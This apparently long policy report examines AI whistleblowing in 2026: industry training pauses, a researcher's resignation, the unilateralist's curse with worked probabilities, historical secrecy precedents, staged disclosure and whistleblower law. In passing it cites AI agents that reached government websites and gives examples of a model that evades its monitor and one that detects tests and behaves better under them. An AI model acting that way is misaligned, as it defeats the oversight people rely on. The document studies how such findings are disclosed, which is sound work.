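OpenAI's pauses were real but short. It said on 30 November that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Yet it paused some training in the summer and released Astra in early September, then paused again and had a stronger model on the market by December. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because a pause in training delays future models, not those that have already finished training, and a company may fix a safety problem in one version before it releases the next. But anyone who took "OpenAI halts training" to mean a long gap between models would have been wrong both times.

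Late in the year, Anthropic made its biggest sacrifice by postponing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

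The same essay contained a much weaker commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

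In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) judged the offer almost worthless. He had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised this to 85. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own reckoning, the 60 to 90 days he recommended might therefore buy roughly enough time, but the 14 days he adopted would not. Both totals overstate the delay, because older models can go on doing research during each wait.

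A more hostile statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, had come out on 18 November, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei's second essay, 12 days later, amounts to a general defence. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that responsible practices spread when rivals see that they attract recruits.

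Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. The company gave something up with the six-week delay, and Amodei asked for rules that companies usually resist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him opposing any federal law that would broadly override stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm. But Anthropic kept releasing stronger models in the months after it called for a slowdown. OpenAI's record on regulation looks worse. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits.

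### The search for a shared speed limit

The developers also had to decide what to slow down. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* said it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

In November Pachocki suggested measuring pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen and is closely related to perplexity. Companies would adopt common limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its own loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", a drawback he thought worth accepting.

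Anthropic responded on 4 December by releasing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which warned against relying on loss alone as a limit. Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. Companies could also respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

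This exchange is a rare case of rivals deliberately showing each other capability information to make a slowdown possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, a joint slowdown needs mutual visibility. Publishing loss curves is a step towards that, but the companies produce the figures themselves and outsiders can't check them.

Others have tried to define the limit by how companies use their computers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a definition of the work that a slowdown would restrict. A definition that covered everything a developer does would be the simplest and the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. They would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than let a company relabel research that speeds up AI. They posted this on 17 November, four months after the petition,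 which suggests how far a popular demand to "pace the frontier" was from an enforceable rule.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted companies to show that their safeguards matched each new level of capability, but TechCrunch noted that they offered few details and gave government no role. Amodei instead proposed legislation covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development.

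### What governments did

The Trump administration was hostile at first. On the day Coxon resigned, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" that month. On 19 September he blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI, announced an "AI Force" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth.

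Ten days later he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee check the results. The accord was voluntary, and much of it resembled what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. It mainly added companies that had so far only praised the idea or stayed out of it. The administration also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so its officials evidently thought some cooperation with Beijing was possible.

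Congress reacted to the resignation within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats and a handful Republicans. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others wanted a special session or a select committee.

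Little came of this before the election. House leaders showed no urgency, and the chamber had only four working days left before election day. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. One senior Democrat said privately of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly so that their own staff would not have to learn about AI.

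States moved faster. On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, on certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors. Neither law limits what a developer may build, but a future limit would need qualified people to check compliance. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In a poll five months earlier, only 6 percent of voters had put AI among their top two issues. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and the exit poll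 combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. The exit poll shows that AI now matters in elections, but not that voters want to stop superintelligence.

Nobody knows yet what the new majority will do. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee because it would take over part of their work. Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said where he stands.

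### Which changes began before the resignation

The dates don't support the story that one researcher forced an industry to slow down by quitting.

| Change | When it began | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism | June | Fast progress in its own AI-assisted research |
| OpenAI's first training pause | July or August | The break-ins disclosed on 21 July |
| California's laws on evaluators and auditors | Before September | Ordinary state legislation |
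| Promises of embedded evaluators | 12 September | Faster progress and the break-ins, perhaps hurried by the resignation |
| New proposals in Congress | Mostly after 8 September | The resignation and the colleagues who backed it |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 25 September | Further break-ins |
| The White House accord | 29 September | The break-ins and the companies' own promises |
| Rival plans for limits and legislation | November | Earlier promises, and probably the election |

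Amodei said two things had convinced him to call for a slowdown. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. His list isn't conclusive, since a chief executive may not want to credit an employee who has just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. But it fits what he and Anthropic had been saying since June. He also published a long essay with a detailed plan four days after the resignation, which suggests he had much of it ready, though the resignation may well have affected its timing.

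OpenAI slowed down after the July disclosure and again in September, after its agents had reached government websites. Its executives had dismissed private warnings from employees months earlier, so the break-ins seem to have influenced the company's decisions more than any warning did.

However, the public knew about the break-ins only because companies disclosed them, and disclosing such evidence is itself a form of warning. Outsiders can investigate a break-in, which they cannot do with an estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The summer therefore offers some support for the view that people take a large danger more seriously once they have seen a smaller example of it.

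New capabilities are the hardest cause to separate from the others. GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical proof appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation and made his claims about superintelligence more believable. They also gave the companies' leaders their own reasons to worry. If Coxon had posted the same words in 2024, far fewer people would probably have listened.

### What the resignation changed

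The resignation's clearest effect was to draw attention. Members of Congress cited it when they called for action, and their proposals followed within days. It also seems to have changed how people understood the break-ins. Lau and colleagues describe public concern as mostly about cybersecurity in August and increasingly about humans losing control of AI in September. Pachocki had made a similar argument two days before Coxon, in the language of a research leader, but Coxon made a better story because he spoke plainly and gave up his equity to do so.

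Attention led to voluntary promises more easily than to binding rules. By December the developers had made several promises, kept some, and replaced others with weaker or vaguer ones, which they could do because nobody had the power to penalise them. The new laws came from California, whose legislature had begun work on them before Coxon spoke, and they deal with who may evaluate AI rather than how fast it may advance. Congress had passed neither of the bills that senators tried to fast-track. It would be unfair to call the warning a political failure already, because three months is a short time for a legislature, even if it is quite long for someone who shares Coxon's timetable.

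The warnings also had some of the bad effects that supporters of discretion predict. Most lawmakers who responded were Democrats, and Trump blamed their party for the public's fears, which may make it harder to keep AI safety out of party politics. Bessent's argument about China shows that talk of powerful AI can strengthen the case for racing, although he could have made it without a warning from Anthropic's staff.

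Signs that the warnings made developers go faster are harder to find. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in the spring, and its main rival answered Amodei's September essay by promising to match it. OpenAI and Anthropic then spent the autumn competing to show who took safety more seriously. Some of that was marketing, but it was close to the opposite of the race that some people had feared a public warning would start.

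## Deciding alone or with others

Jacob Coxon spoke out alone, while more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed their petition together. When an employee and several colleagues have seen the same alarming evidence, the employee must decide whether to act alone or with them, and must guess why they have stayed silent. They may have concluded that releasing the evidence would do harm, they may fear for their jobs, or each may be waiting for someone else to go first.

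### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can release information, the person most in favor of releasing it decides for the whole group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Each person's estimate of the value of acting contains some error, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates it. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

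A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose releasing a test result has a true value of −1, where 0 means no effect and negative values mean harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. Each person releases the result if their own estimate is above zero.

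One person following this rule would release the result 16 percent of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.841^N, which is 58 percent for five people and 97 percent for twenty.

People can correct for this without talking to each other by requiring an estimate well above zero before they release. If each of the five releases the result only when their estimate is above about 0.83, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 16 percent. For twenty people the threshold is about 1.4. They lose little through this caution when release would be good. If the true value of release is +1, at least one of the five will still clear the 0.83 threshold more than 98 percent of the time.

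Bostrom and colleagues calculate somewhat stricter thresholds, 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, which give the best average result when good and bad proposals are equally common. The reasoning is the same. An employee's decision matters most if all the others have decided against release, so the employee should judge the idea as if they had. Refusals from four informed colleagues would be evidence that the employee has missed something.

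The calculation applies only where a single release makes something permanently public. That is true of a training method or a file containing a trained model, because nobody can recall either once it is online. The calculation fits a general warning about extinction much less well, because thousands of people have already given that warning and no single speaker decides whether the public hears it.

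### Waiting for everyone to agree

A cautious group might decide to say nothing until all its members agree. This reverses the problem, because each member then has a veto, and one who underestimates the value of release can block it. If the true value of release is +1, at least one member will block it 58 percent of the time in a group of five and 97 percent of the time in a group of twenty.

| Rule for five people | Harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Useful release (+1) fails to happen |
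|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may release if their estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 1.5% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Staying silent until there is consensus means accepting a high risk of suppressing something useful in order to almost never release something harmful. That tradeoff may be right for the recipe for a dangerous virus, where one mistake could kill millions, but it is wrong for evidence that a company's model is unsafe if the people who could act on the evidence never see it.

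The table assumes that the five people's errors are independent, but colleagues who have read the same memo and attended the same meetings will share some. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, the chance that somebody releases a harmful result falls from 58 to 41 percent, and so does the chance that a single veto blocks a useful one. But a majority vote then goes wrong 11 percent of the time instead of 3. If all five share exactly the same error, they do no better than one person, and every rule that uses a threshold of zero goes wrong 16 percent of the time. Exchanging evidence helps a group because it lets private errors cancel out, but voting doesn't correct an assumption that everyone shares.

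A shared bias can even make it better to let anyone act alone. Suppose all five people own stock in the company and so underestimate the value of disclosure by 1. A release truly worth +1 looks worth 0 to them on average, and a majority will block it half the time. If anyone may act, it gets out 97 percent of the time, while a harmful release gets out only 11 percent of the time. A campaign group that rewards alarm could just as easily have the opposite bias. If its members overestimate the value of disclosure by 1, a harmful release goes ahead 97 percent of the time when anyone may act and half the time under majority rule. An employee therefore needs some idea of which way the people around them lean before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

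### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. A group can do this by pooling its evidence and arguments. Its members can also adjust their own estimates, as with the thresholds above, or let the group decide while continuing to disagree with it, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the group would no longer have several chances to make the same mistake. A majority vote is better, since one extreme estimate can't determine the result. Someone who can't hold a vote can try to imagine how the others would vote.

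These remedies assume that everybody wants the common good, which is doubtful in a company whose staff own shares in it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the people he worked with who had access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replied that many of them had been involved in what the papers revealed. Giving outsiders a vote might have changed the result, and Bostrom and colleagues allow for that. They also point out that people who disapproved of a project early on may never have acquired the means to take part in it. For example, a vote among a frontier developer's employees would leave out researchers who refused to work there on principle.

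Consultation can also spread the information it is supposed to protect. If five employees show a dangerous method to fifteen more people, and all twenty then act on their own judgement, the chance of a harmful release rises from 58 to 97 percent. Discussion can also stall, which benefits anyone who opposes disclosure, and it may never produce agreement. Two inaugural members of a US biosecurity advisory board write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that informed, well-meaning people often couldn't agree about risky virus experiments, because weighing risks against benefits involves value judgements.

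The most serious objection to deciding with others is that a group may suppress a true warning. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of deferring already hold back too many people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity might not have improved history overall, though people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. They answer that the principle matters where the curse is stronger than the pressure to conform. The pressure may well be stronger than the curse at OpenAI, where three former employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety.

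*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains when extra caution is needed. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most where no later check exists, and Armstrong lists rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Future AI fits all three categories. That is a reason to be careful with technical secrets, but it applies at least as strongly to developers. If any of five companies can train a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. A norm that asks only would-be whistleblowers to defer to the group does not address this larger problem.

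### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Physicists tried to agree on secrecy just before the Second World War. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split, Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that the process might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he tried to keep the results from Germany.

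Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the first suggestion with "Nuts!" But in March he agreed to follow the majority and asked Physical Review to delay the Columbia group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that journals record each paper's date, so that nobody lost credit, but delay printing it. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

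Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to keep its results secret. It had already reported that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many. Joliot believed in open science and thought industrial power would come sooner than a bomb. He also worried that rivals would publish first and that his group would then struggle to raise money. The request had been clumsy, too. Szilard's February letter said that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. A letter from Fermi two days after Szilard's didn't mention secrecy. A wrongly worded American press release then convinced the French that the main result was already out.

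The April paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. As the curse predicts, one refusal had defeated a plan that nearly everyone else had accepted. But competition for credit and money contributed as much as honest disagreement did.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed the way to plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but a senior colleague talked him into it. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon for their reactor and turned to a much rarer material, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Two physicists at Berkeley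 did publish a step towards plutonium in June 1940, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped win support for a plan Gregory Breit had already begun, to have a committee of physicists review papers before publication. Within weeks, without any government involvement, the committee was deciding which American papers on fission could appear.

The physicists' secrecy is good evidence that scientists can withhold methods when they are few, share an enemy and publish through a handful of journals. Frontier AI developers are commercial rivals whose staff move between them, and they have no such common enemy. The secrecy also protected a lead in building the weapon, a lead that is of little use to someone who wants nobody to build it.

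Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned American officials about the danger of an atomic bomb, which led to a government uranium committee. In Britain, Joseph Rotblat at first told nobody that a bomb might be possible, then confided in colleagues when war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. These confidential warnings helped to produce the bomb, so someone who briefs officials about superintelligence has reason to worry that the briefing could help to produce it.

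### Asilomar, 1975

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists openly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. They feared that an engineered microbe might escape from a laboratory. The moratorium held until February 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment.

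Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of people escaping the curse by creating a procedure for deciding together. The scientists held off on experiments, and everyone could examine their reasons. But the process was less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides and that the meeting began to set guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability. The discussion focused on technical matters and neglected the people the technology would affect. *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh, 2026) reports that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, complained that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

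A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach. Recombinant DNA was a new academic method with almost no products to sell, and a public agency that funded research could set the rules for it. Frontier developers fund their own research and compete for customers, and a coordinated pause exposes them to antitrust claims. Asilomar's participants could also promise to stop work in their own laboratories, while AI researchers who sign a similar promise can't commit their employers.

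### Mirror life, 2019–2024

The most recent precedent is the case of mirror bacteria, in which several years of private discussion ended with a public warning. These bacteria, which nobody has made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In February 2019, a meeting of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist present, recommended public funding for the idea of making them. The same year, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria. He came to fear that they could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

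In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took it to leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none of them could dismiss it. By late 2023 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Ornes reports that the group also briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments before publication, and reached the Chinese government indirectly.

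On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, and that some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They now recommended that nobody create them and that funders not pay for attempts.

The process was an unusually good example of following the advice to pool evidence. It brought in people with different expertise, invited refutation and included scientists who stood to lose a cherished project. But the main inquiry and the non-profit now continuing it share a funder, so the whole group may share some errors. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, still doubts that mirror organisms would thrive among natural competitors. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China,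 argues against hasty bans on related research that could produce medicines.

Years of discretion also had a drawback. Kate Adamala was on a team that won about $4 million in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell, but she learned of the danger only around 2024. The delay did little harm because the technology was at least a decade away. A frontier AI model would be out of use before a similar five-year consultation ended.

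The warning changed what scientists do. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium, and major charities refused to fund such work. The public hardly reacted, which astonished the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, whom Zadeh interviewed. Binding rules have been slower to follow. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described policy discussions as emerging.

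The disclosure about mirror bacteria doesn't seem to have started a race, which is encouraging for people who want to warn the public about AI. But Adamala and colleagues judged the benefits of mirror bacteria to be limited and thought other methods could supply most of them. Scientists gave up a distant ambition, whereas AI developers would have to give up current revenue and a technology that more than a billion people use. Assessing the risk of mirror life also required no inside information, so any qualified biologist could check the argument, while AI companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models internally.

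### How to consult before a disclosure

In all three cases, the scientists needed other people's cooperation to hold back results or experiments. A public warning requires much less cooperation, so someone who wants to say that AI may be catastrophically dangerous doesn't need to consult every colleague, although a few critics may improve the argument. Consultation matters most before publishing evidence or methods that nobody could take back.

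A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* proposed the principle "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." For example, an engineer who finds that a new model can evade its monitor could describe the finding, but not the working technique, to five people who agree in advance to keep it confidential and abide by the group's decision. At least two should have no stake in the company, and at least one should be likely to object. Each should write down an estimate of the benefits and harms before hearing anyone else's, because people tend to move towards the first opinion they hear.

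The engineer should also set the voting rule and a deadline at the start. A majority is usually better than unanimity, and people who haven't replied by the deadline shouldn't be counted as voting against. The question needs to be specific. Joliot's group received a vague letter from someone it had little reason to follow, and Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

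If most of the five oppose publishing the technique, the engineer should withhold it even if the engineer still disagrees. The group should vote separately on whether to tell anyone that the monitor fails, because that warning helps an attacker much less and other people may need it to protect themselves. Embarrassment to the company should count for little in either vote. The engineer's opinion that the company is moving too fast reveals no technique, so the group has no good claim to a veto over it.

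## Choosing the audience, the timing and the legal route

Once the engineer has decided that somebody outside the team needs to know, they have to choose whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling anyone else. They also need to find out which of those steps the law protects.

### Staged disclosure

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker in private and sets a date for publication. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw but prevents it from delaying disclosure indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, usually allows 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product it had found a flaw in, without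 describing the flaw.

Reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details after it is fixed depends on conditions that many AI concerns don't meet. Someone must be able to fix the flaw within weeks rather than decades, and publishing the details afterwards must do little harm. The researcher also has to be free to publish, which an employee under contract often isn't.

| Concern | Does the routine fit? | What to do |
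|---|---|---|
| A way for a model to evade its monitor | Yes | Tell the developer, then publish after the repair or the deadline |
| A weakness in several developers' models | Mostly | Tell all of them at once, through an evaluator or a government body |
| A flaw in a model that anyone can download | Poorly, because nobody can recall the copies | Warn the likely victims first |
| A powerful training method | No, because no repair makes it safe to publish | Withhold it |
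| A broken safety promise | No, because the company is the subject of the complaint | Go to the board or a regulator, with a short deadline |
| The lack of any way to control superintelligence | No, because nobody can fix it yet | Say so openly now |

A specific flaw that nobody can fix is harder to handle. Suppose the engineer finds that a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, and that no developer knows how to prevent this. A 90-day deadline would pass without a fix. The engineer can still publish that tests of this model are unreliable, which people need to know before they rely on the results, and give the details only to evaluators and other developers. The engineer can publish those details once a condition is met, such as the development of a second kind of test that the model can't detect. The plan also needs a review date, because otherwise a condition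 that is never met would keep the details unpublished indefinitely.

Ninety days is a long time in AI. In the 90 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI withheld one successor over safety concerns and released another. An engineer worried about a coming release might give managers two weeks to respond, then the board two more, then a regulator or evaluator a month, before making a public statement that leaves out the technique. If the release is only ten days away, all of these steps have to happen within that time.

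### Comparing the routes

| Route | Credibility | Reach | Risk to the speaker | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | High if managers know the speaker's work | One company | Usually low, but some employees allege retaliation | Usually kept |
| Regulator | Depends on documents | One office and its powers | Moderate, and legal protection varies | Often kept if the speaker's name stays secret |
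| Outside evaluator | High once the evaluator has repeated the test | The company, and readers of any published report | Moderate if sharing breaks a contract | Usually kept, though the evaluator may risk its own |
| Research paper | High among researchers | Small, unless the press notices | Low with the employer's permission | Kept |
| Joint letter | Grows with the number and seniority of signatories | Wide | Shared among the signatories | Mostly kept if the request is moderate |
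| Press interview | Depends on the outlet and the evidence | Very wide | High without permission | Often lost |
| Resignation | High, because it costs the speaker money | Very wide if anyone notices | Loss of salary and perhaps shares | Lost at once |

These ratings are judgements, and any of them could be different for a particular company. A well-known scientist risks less by giving an interview than a junior engineer on a work visa.

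An internal report is a sensible first step even when the engineer expects a refusal, because it creates a dated record that the company knew about the problem. The emails that OpenAI's executives dismissed did little good at the time, but they made the later newspaper story much harder to deny. The exception is when a manager might destroy evidence or retaliate before anyone else hears of the problem.

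A joint letter can lead to legislation if it contains a request that lawmakers can use. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill, as a direct response to the July petition from employees of AI companies. The bill would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems develop their successors. Monitoring is a much weaker measure than a slowdown, but it would give the government information it needs to judge when a slowdown is necessary.

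Resignation works only once and ends the speaker's access to new evidence. Jacob Coxon's resignation carried unusual weight partly because colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Someone planning to resign should therefore find out privately whether anyone who is staying will confirm the main claim, and use internal and official routes first if there is time.

### When to speak

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they respond to AI too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Someone deciding when to warn governments has a similar problem, because an early warning may prove false, but proof may arrive too late to be useful.

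A false alarm damages credibility, diverts officials from other work, and may reduce support for a later warning that turns out to be true. Nobody has measured these harms for AI, but a simple formula shows how they affect the decision to warn. If a timely warning about a real danger has benefit B and a false alarm does harm C, warning is better than permanent silence when the chance that the danger is real exceeds C/(B + C). If the harm from a false alarm is a tenth of the benefit of a true warning, the threshold is about 9 percent.

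Someone who always warned at a 9 percent probability would be wrong about ten times for every time they were right, and people would soon stop listening. Each false alarm would therefore do more harm than the last. A speaker can limit this harm by stating the uncertainty at the start. If the monitoring turns out to work, a speaker who said "There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that our monitoring fails, and this test would settle it" will lose less credibility than one who confidently predicted failure.

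The engineer can also wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, a timely warning would do 10 units of good, and a false alarm would do 1 unit of harm. The expected benefit of warning now is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. A three-month experiment would settle the question and remove the risk of a false alarm, but it would delay a true warning. Waiting is better only if the later warning would still do more than 60 percent as much good. It probably would if the concern is a model that will not exist for two years, and probably wouldn't if the company plans to release the model next month.

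Different audiences also need different amounts of proof. A manager can postpone a test because of a suspicion and resume it a week later, but a legislature may take years to correct a law. The engineer can therefore reasonably tell a manager about a 5 percent chance of danger and wait for much stronger evidence before asking for a law.

### Contracts and the "right to warn" letter

AI companies have used two kinds of contract term to limit what their employees can say. A confidentiality term restricts sharing information, such as test results or training methods. A non-disparagement term restricts criticism, even when it reveals nothing secret, so an employee could break one just by saying "I think this company is reckless."

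In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Whistleblowers also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it has since corrected the agreements.

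In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risk
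- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- let employees voice risk-related concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed

The last request amounts to staged disclosure. Employees would keep secrets inside official channels while those channels work, and could go public when they don't. The weakness is that somebody has to decide when a channel has failed, and a company that is still reviewing a complaint after six months will say that its channel hasn't.

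The Hustle (2024), a business newsletter, placed the letter in a long series of largely ignored expert warnings and doubted that letters could outweigh the influence of the money going into AI. But it noted that this one asked for protection for people who speak out instead of repeating that AI was dangerous. Congress received its first serious bill on such protection 11 months later. The letter was only partly responsible for the bill, but it had described a gap that a law could fill.

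### Whom the law protects

The table shows the main provisions that apply to an employee of a frontier developer, along with the leading federal proposal.

| Law | Who has protection | For what kind of report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | Employees | Any violation of law | Government, law enforcement, or someone in the company with authority over the person or the problem |
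| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the person or the problem |
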